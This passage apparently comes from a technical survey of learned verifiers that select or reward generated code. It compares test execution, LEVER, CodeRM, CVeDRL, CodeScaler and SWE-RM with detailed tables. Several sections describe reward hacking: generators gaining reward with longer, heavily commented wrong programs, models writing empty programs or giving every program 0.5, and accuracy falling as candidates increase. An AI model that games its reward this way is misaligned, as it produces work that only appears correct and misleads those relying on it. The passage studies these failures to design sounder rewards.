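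The verifier beat majority vote on CodeContests, but majority vote was a weak baseline there. The programs are long, and on average 127 of the 128 candidates for a problem had different texts, so there was rarely a majority. On HumanEval, where functions are shorter and candidates repeat more often, majority vote picked a correct program for about five more of the 164 problems than the verifier did. The verifier won on MBPP. The verifiers were not trained on HumanEval or MBPP.

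CodeContests has only 165 test problems, so after ten tests the verifier's lead over the vote is one or two problems. The verifier's 18.06% is an average over six training runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.67% to 18.45%. This interval lies above the vote's 17.12%, but it reflects only variation between training runs, not the small number of problems. Orlanski and colleagues report a 7.58% loss in accuracy compared with running all tests. This is the average relative loss across three benchmarks, and the loss on CodeContests alone is 12.7%.

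More varied candidates also improved the verifier's results only slightly. When the generator's temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, the share of CodeContests problems with at least one correct candidate rose from 12.40% to 20.69%, but the share for which the 1.5B verifier, used on its own, picked a correct program rose only from 5.38% to 6.34%.

### Filtering before ranking

Orlanski and colleagues call a fast filter followed by a learned verifier "staged verification". The filter removes candidates that don't compile, have linter errors, or fail the first few tests. The verifier then ranks the rest. A program that fails any valid test is wrong, so a filter made of tests can remove a correct program only if it runs longer than the filter's three-second limit.

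Checking the syntax first raised the 1.5B verifier's accuracy on CodeContests from 6.34% to 6.58%, while running ten tests first raised it to 18.06%. To explain the difference, Orlanski and colleagues checked where the verifier had ranked the removed candidates among all 128. Candidates with syntax errors had an average rank of 97. The verifier had already put most of them near the bottom, even though its training data contained no such programs. Candidates that failed tests had an average rank of 65. Removing a candidate changes the final choice only if that candidate would have come first, so a filter is most useful when it removes programs that the verifier ranks highly.

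However, the average rank is weak evidence for this explanation. On CodeContests, ten tests removed about 93% of the candidates, and the average rank of such a large group has to be near the middle. Even if the verifier had ranked all 119 removed candidates last, their average rank would have been 69. The rise in accuracy is better evidence, because accuracy could rise only if the verifier had often put a wrong program first.

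The filter also raises throughput with the 1.5B verifier from 23 to 66 candidates per second, because the verifier has to process fewer than a tenth of them.

Most of the improvement comes from the tests rather than the ranking. Filtering with ten tests and then voting reaches 17.12%, and replacing the vote with the verifier adds 0.94 points while nearly halving the speed. For two smaller generators, Orlanski and colleagues found false-positive rates of 80% to 86% with one randomly chosen test and 51% to 60% with ten. Different random choices changed these rates by only a few points, so it doesn't seem to matter much which tests the filter uses. The rates are presumably the share of surviving programs that are wrong, since a single test removes most candidates. If so, about half the programs that pass ten tests are still wrong, and a verifier could still help by ranking the correct ones higher.

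But one could also run the remaining tests on the programs that survive the first ten. If ten tests process 121 programs per second, and the 7% that survive each take as long as an average program does on the full suite, the whole procedure would process about 30 programs per second. This estimate is rough, because survivors may run faster or slower than average, but it suggests that perfect selection is possible at about half the speed of ten tests plus a verifier, and ten times the speed of running every test on every candidate. Orlanski and colleagues leave this comparison to future work, although it matters most for deciding whether their verifier is worth using when a full suite exists.

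### Small bugs that verifiers overrate

One program that the verifier ranked third among the candidates for its problem contains the expression `int(prefix[-1] / x)`, where the correct version has `prefix[-1] // x`. Both look like division that drops the remainder, but they round negative numbers differently:

```
int(-3 / 2)    # -1, rounded towards zero
-3 // 2        # -2, rounded down
```

They can also differ for large positive numbers because `/` produces a floating-point number with limited precision. For example, `int((10**17 + 1) / 1)` loses the final 1.

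Orlanski and colleagues found other mistakes of this kind among highly ranked programs that failed the first test. Some programs used `/` in a binary search, which produces positions such as 5.5, and others removed items from a collection while looping over it. A single run on a suitable input distinguishes such a program from a correct one. According to the researchers, a network gives both nearly the same score because their tokens are nearly the same.

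The published figures support a modest version of this claim. In CodeContests, 2.9% of all candidates use `/` for `//`, compared with 3.4% of those that the verifier ranked in its top 16, so the verifier doesn't seem to penalize it. Orlanski and colleagues also write that three patterns are 20 to 46 times as common in overrated programs as in correct ones. Their table instead compares the top 16 with all candidates, and every pattern in it is less than twice as common in the top 16.

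Two of those three patterns are not necessarily bugs. The loop condition `while len(x) > 0` behaves like `while x` for an ordinary list, and Python's integers do not overflow, although one printed example is based on the assumption that they do. Together, the five patterns in the CodeContests table occur in less than a tenth of the top-ranked programs, so they probably explain only a small part of why the verifier chooses wrong programs.

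### Letting the verifier read the output

A verifier that is given a program's output doesn't have to predict it. In *LEVER*, Ni, Iyer and colleagues (2023) ran every candidate and gave the verifier the problem, the program and the result of the run, which could be a database table, a number or an error message. The verifier estimated the probability that the program was correct.

LEVER multiplies this estimate by the generator's own probability for the program, and adds up the products for all candidates with the same result:

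score(y) = Σ P_gen(y′ | x) × P_ver(correct | x, y′, E(y′))

Here x is the problem, E(y) is the result of running program y, and the sum runs over all distinct candidates y′ for which E(y′) = E(y). Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a question about how many students in a class are between 20 and 30 years old. The generator writes database queries:

| Query | Result | Generator's probability | Verifier's probability | Product | Score |
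|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the students' names | John, … | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Counts students | 5 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Counts students, conditions in another order | 5 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Uses a column that doesn't exist | error | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The generator's top-ranked query returns names, but the answer should be a number. The verifier can detect this from the result alone. The two counting queries share a score because they return the same result.

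With an OpenAI Codex model generating the programs, LEVER did better than two simpler rules on all four benchmarks. Spider and WikiTableQuestions require database queries, and the other two benchmarks require Python programs.

| Benchmark | Most probable program | Discard crashes, then most probable | LEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 75.3% | 77.3% | 81.9% |
| WikiTableQuestions | 53.0% | 54.9% | 65.8% |
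| GSM8K | 67.2% | 72.6% | 84.5% |
| MBPP | 62.0% | 60.2% | 68.9% |

These were the best results at the time on all four benchmarks, and the verifiers had only about 0.5% as many parameters as the generator. When Ni and colleagues hid the execution results from the verifier, accuracy fell by 6.6 points on WikiTableQuestions and 5.6 on MBPP, where many candidates crashed, but by only 3.0 on Spider and 1.2 on GSM8K. So the execution results helped most with programs that crashed, which a simple filter could also have removed.

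When LEVER chose a wrong program although a correct one was available, the most common reason was that the wrong program's result had the same type and a similar range as the correct one's. Its verifiers were good at separating obvious failures from the rest, but on three of the four benchmarks their scores ranked the top programs poorly. The generator's probabilities usually ranked those programs better, and multiplying the two scores worked best on all four benchmarks. This is a good reason to include the generator's probability in the score, though CodeRanker and the verifiers of Orlanski and colleagues leave it out.

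Adding up the scores of database queries that return the same result can favor a wrong answer, because many wrong queries return 0 or an empty table and their combined score can exceed that of the correct query. In tests with two weaker generators on Spider, LEVER did slightly better without this step.

Most importantly, LEVER needs code it can run. The queries and the GSM8K programs take no input, so one run gives the program's answer to the question. A function such as `next_perfect_square` needs an input, and the choice of input matters. Candidate C correctly returns 9 for 6, but it returns 36 for 36, an error that a verifier can catch just by checking whether the output is greater than the input.

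### Verifiers that write tests

A model can also write tests that are then run to judge the candidate programs. In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, CodeRM-8B, to write unit tests. Each test is a set of inputs with expected outputs, and a candidate passes only if all its outputs match. The method chooses the candidate that passes the most tests.

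To produce training data, Ma and colleagues had a larger Llama model write tests for problems with known solutions. They repaired some of the tests that the known solution failed, and kept only tests that it passed. They then discarded tests that wrong programs from a weaker model also passed.

In *CVeDRL*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with only 0.6 billion parameters for the same task. The table shows their comparison on 168 LiveCodeBench problems and on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add tests to the two original benchmarks.

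| Benchmark | Generator | Random choice | CodeRM-8B | CVeDRL-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Llama 3 8B | 53.43% | 72.13% | 72.14% |
| HumanEval+ | GPT-4o-mini | 82.57% | 86.49% | 87.05% |
| MBPP+ | Llama 3 8B | 49.17% | 66.63% | 66.79% |
| MBPP+ | GPT-4o-mini | 71.32% | 75.18% | 76.93% |
| LiveCodeBench | Llama 3 8B | 11.74% | 15.24% | 16.75% |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o-mini | 34.90% | 39.18% | 39.31% |

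Both models help in every row, and the small one is as good as the large one. Ma and colleagues also tried a reward model that reads and scores each program. On MBPP+ it lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 71.59% to 69.00%, while CodeRM raised it to 75.20%. The reward model was a general model of human preferences that had not been trained on execution outcomes, so the result is weak evidence about learned verifiers for code.

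Individual CodeRM tests are unreliable. Ma and colleagues found that a single test rejected 39% of correct programs and accepted 11% of wrong ones. Choosing by many such tests still works because right and wrong candidates usually both fail a test with a wrong expected output, which leaves their order unchanged. A bad test does harm when a wrong candidate passes it and a right one fails. For example, C would pass a test that expects 36 for the input 36, and D would fail it. CodeRM is given a candidate program as well as the problem when it writes a test, so it could copy such a mistake from C.

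Shi and colleagues reward their model for tests that agree with a correct program and execute many of its branches. Let c be the share of branches that a test covers. The coverage part of the reward is

(e^(αc) − 1) / (e^α − 1)

where α sets how strongly the reward favours high coverage. With α = 3, covering half the branches earns 0.18 and covering 90% earns 0.73. In a linear reward they would earn 0.5 and 0.9, so the curved version gives the model more reason to reach the last few branches. The model also earns more for passing tests on code that looks complicated. It gets −2 for a test that crashes and between −2 and −1 for a wrong expected output.

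This reward does not depend on whether a test rejects wrong programs. For example, a test on 6 and −5 executes both branches of D and passes, so it earns full coverage, but C passes it too. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are better at filtering out incorrect code than at establishing that a program is correct. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) addresses this problem more directly by basing the reward for a generated test on which programs pass it. One model writes both the programs and the tests, and real tests are used to measure how good each program is.

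On HumanEval+, 86% of CVeDRL's tests agreed with the correct program, compared with 33% of CodeRM's. The 33% is far below the 61% implied by Ma and colleagues' own measurement of CodeRM, so the two groups must have measured agreement differently. CodeRM's lower score is also partly due to its longer tests, which had about seven assertions each, while CVeDRL's had fewer than three. One wrong assertion fails the whole test. If assertions fail independently, about 86% of CodeRM's assertions and 94% of CVeDRL's were right.

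Shi and colleagues also derive a condition on p, the probability that a test's expected outputs are right:

p ≥ (1 + √((2/M) × ln(N × (1 − q) / (1 − q′)))) / (1 + c)

N is the number of candidates, M is the number of tests, q is the probability that a given candidate is correct, q′ is the desired probability of choosing a correct one, and c is now the average coverage. With 100 candidates, half of them correct, a goal of 90%, a coverage of 0.97 and 100 tests, p must be at least 0.69. CodeRM's tests fall short of this by either measurement, yet selection with them works well. With ten tests, the bound is above 1, which is impossible to meet, but CVeDRL's accuracy levelled off at about ten tests. The condition is therefore far stricter than selection requires in practice.

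The claim that CVeDRL is more than 20 times faster than CodeRM is based on tokens per second divided by the number of parameters. The time per step fell from 1.78 to 0.66 seconds, a 2.7-fold speedup.

For competition problems, working out the expected outputs can be as hard as solving the problem. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model to write only test inputs. The model gets two candidate programs and can run them as it searches. Its reward is 1 for a valid input on which their outputs differ, 0 if the outputs are the same, and −1 for an invalid input. To choose a program, the method runs all candidates on the inputs the model found. On each input, the candidates with the most common output get a point.

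Random inputs do badly because few of them make the programs return different results. C and D differ only on perfect squares. There are 31 of these from 1 to 1,000, so sixteen random inputs from this range would miss them all about 60% of the time. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, Ma and colleagues found that 16 of the benchmark's own inputs worked much better than 64 random ones, and that their trained model's inputs worked better still. They report gains of up to 10 to 15 points across five benchmarks. The method assumes that correct programs are the largest group with the same output, so if a generator writes C more often than D, C gets the point for the input 36.

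### Retraining a verifier on its own mistakes

One way to correct a verifier that overrates certain wrong programs is to add them to its training data. Sorokin, Sedykh and Malykh (2025) tried this in *Iterative Self-Training for Code Generation via Reinforced Re-Ranking*. They first trained their verifier, RewardRanker, on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to competition problems. They then used PPO to train a generator to write programs that the verifier scores highly, ran the generator's new programs on tests, and collected the wrong ones with high scores, called hard negatives. Finally, they retrained the verifier with the new examples.

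This is a sensible way to find programs that a verifier overrates, since PPO pushes the generator towards producing them. The table shows the share of HumanEval problems solved when the benchmark is translated into several languages. The generator and the verifier have 6.7 billion parameters each, and the verifier chooses among ten programs.

| Method | Python | C++ | Bash | Average of eight languages |
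|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator without a verifier | 78.9% | 63.4% | 36.7% | 66.1% |
| First version of RewardRanker | 78.9% | 75.7% | 41.4% | 69.9% |
| Retrained with hard negatives | 80.2% | 77.9% | 38.2% | 69.7% |
| Retrained with self-training examples | 81.7% | 79.2% | 39.6% | 70.9% |

Hard negatives raised the results for Python and C++, lowered them for Bash, and barely changed the average. The last version did better. Its new examples apparently included correct programs as well as hard negatives, although Sorokin and colleagues don't describe the difference precisely. A full second round of training raised the average by only one point, and they report no repeated runs.

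On MBPP, the generator alone solved 65.4% of problems, RewardRanker solved 69.9%, and a version of LEVER that Sorokin and colleagues rebuilt with the same generator solved 69.4%. The half-point difference between RewardRanker and LEVER is too small to show that either is better, but matching LEVER is a good result because RewardRanker runs no code when it chooses.

### When each choice pays

For short programs with tests, running the code is usually the best way to pick the right one. Orlanski and colleagues calculate that, at January 2026 cloud prices, processing 100,000 CodeContests programs costs $0.69 with ten tests and a vote, $1.30 to $2.40 with tests and a learned verifier, and $28 with the full test suite. Even $28 is a small sum if a correct program has any value, so the full suite seems the natural choice except at very large scale.

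Orlanski and colleagues expect learned verifiers to be most useful when each run needs a container and a set of installed libraries, but they tested only single-file programs. Sun and colleagues tested a verifier on real GitHub issues. It writes a predicted test report before giving a verdict, and using it to choose among eight attempts raised the share of solved issues from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two verifiers that only give a score reached 59.4% and 59.6%. The written report may explain the difference, but one of the score-only verifiers was also less than half the size.

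Even for such projects, combining a learned verifier with whatever tests can be run can be worthwhile. *R2E-Gym* (2025) reports that the combination did clearly better than either method alone. The verifier can itself take a lot of compute, because it may have to read an agent's long record of work for every attempt. *LatentSift* (2026) describes a way to filter attempts first so that the verifier reads fewer of them.

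When no tests are available, a system can pick a program by voting, by a learned score or by generating tests. Generated tests need a sandbox and many model calls. *CodeScaler* (2026) reports that a learned score can match them at a tenth of the latency, which would favour the score when a user is waiting for an answer.

The strength of the generator matters too. The next table compares a vote against the 1.5B verifier for each of the five generators that Orlanski and colleagues tried, after one test has removed the obvious failures.

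| Generator | HumanEval, vote | HumanEval, verifier | CodeContests, vote | CodeContests, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500M | 64.05% | 74.18% | 1.39% | 2.02% |
| 1.5B | 72.17% | 77.90% | 4.92% | 5.60% |
| 3B | 82.39% | 84.01% | 9.65% | 11.39% |
| 7B | 87.62% | 85.98% | 15.72% | 16.86% |
| 14B | 88.67% | 86.89% | 22.76% | 25.52% |

On HumanEval, the verifier added ten points for the weakest generator but made the choice worse for the two strongest. When a generator is usually right, the program it writes most often is a good guess, and a smaller verifier that overrides that choice does more harm than good. On CodeContests, nearly every program is different, so picking the most common one helps little. There the verifier helped with all five generators, and most with the largest. How much a verifier helps therefore depends less on the generator's size than on how often the generator repeats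 a correct answer to the given problem.

Drawing more candidates can reduce accuracy when the verifier can be fooled. Ma and colleagues saw this in one setting of the CodeRM experiments, and Cobbe and colleagues had seen a similar drop in mathematics. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of such results, calls this effect reward hacking. Users of a learned verifier therefore have to tune the number of candidates on problems with known answers.

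## Can a learned verifier replace tests as the reward in training?

Training on a verifier's score changes the generator, so mistakes in the score affect what the generator writes next. This doesn't happen when the verifier only chooses among finished programs. In a few recent experiments, training on a learned score alone has matched or slightly beaten training on tests. Other verifiers made poor rewards, including some that were good at choosing among finished programs.

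### Why a reward is harder than a ranking

Take the four candidates for `next_perfect_square` again, with verifier scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7. GRPO compares each reward with the average of its group, so tests and verifier would give these advantages:

| Candidate | Test reward | Advantage from tests | Verifier score | Advantage from verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.58 | 0.1 | −1.46 |
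| B | 0 | −0.58 | 0.4 | −0.37 |
| C | 0 | −0.58 | 0.8 | +1.10 |
| D | 1 | +1.73 | 0.7 | +0.73 |

Suppose the generator writes a wrong program, C, and a correct one, D, and the verifier scores C higher. Training on test results makes only D more likely. Training on the verifier's scores makes both more likely, but C gains more. The generator then writes C more often, the verifier overrates it again, and further training makes it more likely still. Best-of-n selection with the same scores would return one wrong program but wouldn't change the generator.

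Training the generator also causes a distribution shift. It rewards any program that the verifier scores highly, including kinds the verifier has never seen, so the generator's output moves away from the programs the verifier was trained on.

Reward hacking means a generator raises its reward without getting better at the task. Two programs printed in *CodeScaler* show how it could start. The task is to count the swaps of neighbouring balls needed to move all black balls (1) to the right and all white balls (0) to the left. A correct program of 278 characters scored 4.0. A wrong program of 661 characters, with comments on most of its steps, scored 7.5. The wrong program counts the swaps needed to move the black balls to the left instead, so it returns 1 rather than 0 for `01`, which is already in order. A generator trained on such scores could raise its reward by writing longer programs with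 more comments, whether or not they work.

A model that both writes programs and earns rewards for judging them can hack the reward in other ways. *$V_1$* (2026) warns that such a model may start writing empty programs because they are easy to recognise as wrong. It may also give every program a safe score of 0.5. To discourage this, training can reward only scores near 0 or 1.

A learned verifier can also give programs different scores when they all fail their tests. It might score a group of four failing programs 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 and 3.9. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same as for scores of 1, 4, 7 and 10. The generator can learn from problems it never solves if the small differences reflect which program is closest to correct, but if they are noise, GRPO gives them as much weight as real differences.

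### How CodeScaler was built

CodeScaler is an 8-billion-parameter verifier. Its developers first trained a generator, Qwen3-8B-Base, with tests as the reward on DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 competition problems with carefully checked tests. They kept the programs it wrote during training because these vary widely in quality and resemble the ones the verifier will later score. From the last 150 of 250 training steps, they formed 52,574 pairs, each with a program that passed every test and one that failed at least one.

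They then augmented about 30% of the data with mismatched pairs, in which the negative example is a program written for a different problem. These pairs are meant to stop a generator from earning reward with good code that doesn't address the problem. Adding them raised AUROC from 0.911 to 0.990 on held-out data that included mismatched programs. Much of that increase probably comes from the mismatched programs, which are easier to reject than a near miss such as C.

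The verifier trains on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. It starts from SkyworkRM, a general model of human preferences.

Two safeguards apply when CodeScaler serves as a reward. A response must contain exactly one block of code, and the code must parse as valid Python. For a raw score r, the reward is then

R = ln(1 + e^r) if the code is valid, and 0 otherwise

The logarithm is always positive, so invalid code, which gets zero, always has the lowest reward. A valid program with a raw score of −2 gets 0.13, and one with a score of 5 gets 5.01. Without this step, the program at −2 would score below invalid code, and the generator could get a higher reward by writing code that does not parse. The formula also compresses low scores, so programs with raw scores of −6 and −2 get rewards only 0.12 apart.

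GRPO trains the generator on eight programs per problem, with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. CodeScaler found that this penalty, which many recent recipes omit, helped keep training stable.

### Training with CodeScaler and with tests

The developers compared rewards by training two generators on DeepCoder. The table shows the percentage of correct programs, averaged over LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, MBPP and a set of problems from the competition site Codeforces. AceCodeRM is an earlier 7-billion-parameter reward model for code.

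| Reward | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-14B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 24.96 | 31.79 |
| SkyworkRM | 29.33 | 35.08 |
| AceCodeRM | 33.19 | 38.17 |
| Tests | 37.01 | 39.12 |
| CodeScaler | 38.56 | 43.35 |

Of the three reward models, only CodeScaler beat tests, but its lead with the 8B generator is just 1.55 points, about half of which comes from the Codeforces problems. CodeScaler and tests are level on MBPP. The results have no error bars, and a second training run could plausibly change a difference of this size.

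CodeScaler's 4.23-point lead with the 14B generator looks more reliable, but the run that used tests as the reward may have gone unusually badly. That run scored 75.45% on MBPP, slightly below the 8B generator trained with the same reward (76.01%), while even AceCodeRM brought the 14B generator to 81.22%. MBPP accounts for more than a third of CodeScaler's lead.

CodeScaler also relied on tests in this comparison. It had learned from test results on the same DeepCoder problems, so its scores reflected those results. The whole process required a complete training run with tests, then training the verifier, and then training the generator. A fairer baseline would give the extra computation to the test-based run.

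The other two training sets, KodCode and rStarCoder, give better evidence on whether CodeScaler can replace tests, because it was not trained on their problems. Both contain synthetic problems with automatically generated tests.

| Training problems | 8B, tests | 8B, CodeScaler | 14B, tests | 14B, CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KodCode | 33.54 | 35.26 | 37.73 | 39.44 |
| rStarCoder | 35.43 | 36.07 | 38.42 | 40.60 |

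CodeScaler won all four comparisons by 0.6 to 2.2 points, but against weaker tests. In one rStarCoder problem, the input can be as large as 30, but the tests only go up to 9, so a program whose running time grows exponentially with the input passes them all. CodeScaler, which learned from good tests on one set of problems, seems to provide a better reward than poor tests on another set.

The developers added 20,000 generated problems with no tests to DeepCoder, and the 8B generator reached 39.60. They report a gain of 14.64 points over the untrained model, but training on DeepCoder alone had already produced 13.60 of them, so the untested problems added about one point. In the same setting, training with SkyworkRM collapsed as responses grew extremely long, and a generator trained with AceCodeRM got steadily worse.

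### What made CodeScaler work

The CodeScaler paper attributes the model's advantage over tests to denser rewards: it gives different scores to programs that all pass or all fail. But SkyworkRM's rewards are just as dense, and it did much worse, so density alone cannot be enough. In an ablation, adding the two safeguards to SkyworkRM raised the 8B generator's average from 29.33 to 32.00, and then replacing SkyworkRM with CodeScaler raised it to 38.56. Most of the improvement therefore came from the new training data.

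A learned reward can be worse than the tests it replaces if its labels come from weak tests. The generator trained on rStarCoder solved 11.58% of the Codeforces problems when its reward was a version of CodeScaler trained on programs and test results from KodCode. It solved 15.95% with the usual version of CodeScaler and 13.19% with rStarCoder's own tests.

AceCodeRM's looser labels are a less convincing explanation for its weakness. They count a program as correct if it passes more than 80% of the tests. When CodeScaler's own recipe used a 70% threshold, the generator's average fell only from 38.56 to 37.94. The fall came mainly from MBPP, while results on CodeContests and Codeforces improved. AceCodeRM was more than five points behind CodeScaler, so most of the gap must have other causes. One may be that AceCodeRM apparently ran without the safeguards.

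All of these rewards partly teach the generator to write valid code. Early in training with CodeScaler, the share of invalid responses rose to between 30% and 37%. By step 250 it had fallen to about 7% for the 8B generator and 1.3% for the larger one. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* that a reward based on static checks alone, with no tests and no learned verifier, improved three of the four models they trained. A learned reward ought therefore to beat a static-check baseline.

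The developers also looked for signs of reward hacking. Among the highest-scoring programs in each group, wrong ones were on average 28% longer than correct ones. Among the lowest-scoring programs, correct ones were half as long as wrong ones. A generator could exploit this bias toward longer code. But when the developers extended one training run from 250 to 650 steps, the share of correct programs kept rising along with the score. The bias was apparently too weak to stop this improvement within that time, at least for one 8B generator.

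CodeScaler also chooses well among finished programs. By choosing one of every eight programs from two generators outside the Qwen family, it raised their CodeContests results from 18.41% to 25.10% and from 15.90% to 21.76%. But how well a verifier chose among programs did not predict how well it worked as a reward. The next table gives average best-of-8 accuracy on programs from a separate 7B generator, and the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base after training.

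| Verifier | Best-of-8 accuracy | Generator after training |
|---|---|---|
| SkyworkRM, 8B | 41.17 | 29.33 |
| AceCodeRM, 7B | 40.48 | 33.19 |
| CodeScaler, 1.7B | 38.16 | 35.40 |
| CodeScaler, 4B | 39.82 | 37.20 |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 44.15 | 38.56 |

Among the first four rows, the two verifiers that were best at choosing worked worst as training rewards. The safeguards only partly explain this, because SkyworkRM reached just 32.00 even with them.

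### Two verifiers that choose equally well

Shum and colleagues found a more striking case while developing SWE-RM, a verifier for software agents. An agent works on an issue over many steps, and the verifier reads the full record of these steps (the trajectory), including the commands, their output and the final patch. The verifier is then asked whether the agent resolved the issue, and its score is the probability it gives to the token YES.

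In early experiments, Shum and colleagues trained two verifiers on 20,000 trajectories each and used them to choose among attempts and as rewards in training. The conference version of their paper gives the exact AUROC and calibration figures.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from choosing among attempts | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
| AUROC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.077 | 0.210 |
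| Correct to incorrect training examples | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Sources of training problems | several | one |
| Training with it as the reward | steady improvement | collapse |

Choosing among several attempts depends only on which one the verifier scores highest, while training uses the scores of all of them. Shum and colleagues therefore conclude that a verifier used as a reward needs a high AUROC and good calibration, as well as the ability to pick a good attempt.

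Calibration error fell from 0.481 with 500 training examples to 0.067 with 100,000, though it rose from 0.158 to 0.232 between 2,000 and 5,000. Verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could get worse at choosing among attempts as the number of attempts grew. The benefit of more data for choosing levelled off at about 25,000 examples.

The final SWE-RM was trained on about 100,000 trajectories and can read up to 256,000 tokens at once, whereas a verifier limited to 32,000 tokens could read only 12.5% of the trajectories in full. On SWE-bench Verified, using SWE-RM to choose among 32 attempts raised the share of issues Qwen3-Coder-Flash resolved from 51.6% to 62.0%. That is a gain of 10.4 points, compared with 7.6 points for the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max.

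### Does training need calibrated scores?

The comparison of A and B cannot answer this, because B is worse in both AUROC and calibration, and either could have caused the collapse. The two verifiers were also trained on different mixtures of agents and problems, so B may have had specific weaknesses that neither metric measures. A third verifier, which Shum and colleagues call poorly calibrated, also worked badly as a reward, but it also had a lower AUROC and only 5,000 training examples.

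There is also a mathematical reason to doubt the role of calibration. Shum and colleagues used group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a variant of GRPO that limits updates by the probability of a whole response instead of each token. It still subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a distorted verifier gives a × r + b instead of r, with a above zero, then

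(a × r_i + b − (a × mean + b)) / (a × standard deviation) = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

so the advantages are unchanged. Halving every score, or adding 0.2 to every score for one difficult issue, can ruin the calibration and has no effect on training.

In an appendix, Shum and colleagues argue that poor calibration biases the updates. Their derivation uses a simpler method that multiplies each update by the raw score. They write that it extends easily to GRPO, but it doesn't for the kind of distortion described above. Calibration can still matter when a distortion stretches some gaps between scores more than others, for example if a verifier gives nearly 1 to every patch that looks plausible.

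A perfectly calibrated verifier can also be useless as a reward. Suppose an agent resolves one issue in 30% of its attempts and another in 80%. A verifier that scores every attempt at the first issue 0.3 and every attempt at the second 0.8 is perfectly calibrated. With equally many attempts at each, its pooled AUROC is 0.75, close to A's 0.764. But all attempts at the same issue get the same score, so every advantage is zero. An AUROC computed separately for each issue would be a better guide to how well a verifier will work in this kind of training.

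One could test the effect of calibration alone by applying an increasing function to A's scores that raises the calibration error to 0.210 without changing their order, then training with the altered scores. If training still went smoothly, B's poor ranking or its blind spots would more likely be the cause of the collapse. Changing the ratio of correct to incorrect examples in a verifier's training data has nearly the same effect as altering the scores this way. With eight incorrect examples for each correct one instead of a 2:1 ratio, the calibration error on Qwen3-Coder-Flash's attempts rose from 0.080 to 0.349, while AUROC fell only from 0.805 to 0.778. Shum and colleagues did not report training a generator with each of these verifiers.

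### Replacing tests or adding to them

The best-known result of SWE-RM as a reward is a gain of three points on SWE-bench Verified, from 51.8% with tests to 54.8%. The better result came from a reward that uses both. With s as SWE-RM's score between 0 and 1, the reward is

1 + s if the patch passes the tests, −0.5 + s if the agent did not finish, and s otherwise

A reward can combine the verifier's score, s, with a fixed bonus for passing the tests, so that a patch that fails never earns more than one that passes. The score matters most when all attempts pass or all fail. Calibration has a clearer role here than in a purely learned reward, because the size of s determines how much it counts relative to the bonus.

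SWE-RM alone improved the agent faster than tests at first, but did less well later in training. On four other benchmarks, SWE-RM alone and tests alone ended up nearly equal:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
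| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

A different design can inspect the project. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, built a verifier that asks itself two to four questions about an issue, searches the project's files for answers and then scores the patch. It runs none of the project's code. The table shows the share of GitHub issues that an agent with 9 billion parameters resolved on three benchmarks, before and after training with different rewards:

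| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this stage) | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| DeepSWE verifier | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
| Dockerless | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

The final results with Dockerless are close to those with tests, as Zeng and colleagues say, but this stage of training achieved little with any reward. Tests added 1.8, 3.6 and 0.4 points on the three benchmarks, so even a useless reward that did no damage would have finished within four points of them. Dockerless kept most of the gain on the first two benchmarks and none on the third. It also needs a correct reference patch for every issue, which is available only for issues that developers have already fixed.

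If a problem has no tests, a model can write them. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training a 14-billion-parameter generator with rewards from tests written by a 4-billion-parameter model worked about as well as training it with rewards from the real tests.

If tests are available, the learned score can be limited to cases where it agrees with them. Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, train a critic alongside the generator, so that it keeps up with the generator's current mistakes. The advantage of program i becomes

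A_i + 0.5 × ρ × S_i

where A_i is the usual advantage from tests, S_i is the critic's score after the same normalization, and ρ is the rank correlation between scores and test results within the group. For the four candidates at the start of this section, ρ is 0.26. C's advantage changes only from −0.58 to −0.44, so training still discourages it even though the critic scored it highest.

Cao and He report that an 8-billion-parameter generator averages 48.3% on six benchmarks with their method, compared with 44.9% when trained with tests alone. Their run used eight programs per problem and the test-only run used 16, so extra sampling does not explain the difference. But if every program in a group fails, the test results don't vary, so the safeguard has no correlation to compute and the critic has no basis for a correction. This happens on the hardest problems, where tests give no guidance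 and a learned score could help most. SWE-RM's combined reward does use the score there, at the risk of amplifying noise.

A survey, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), similarly recommends basing the reward on execution wherever possible and counting learned preferences only when the code is correct.

### How much random error can a reward contain?

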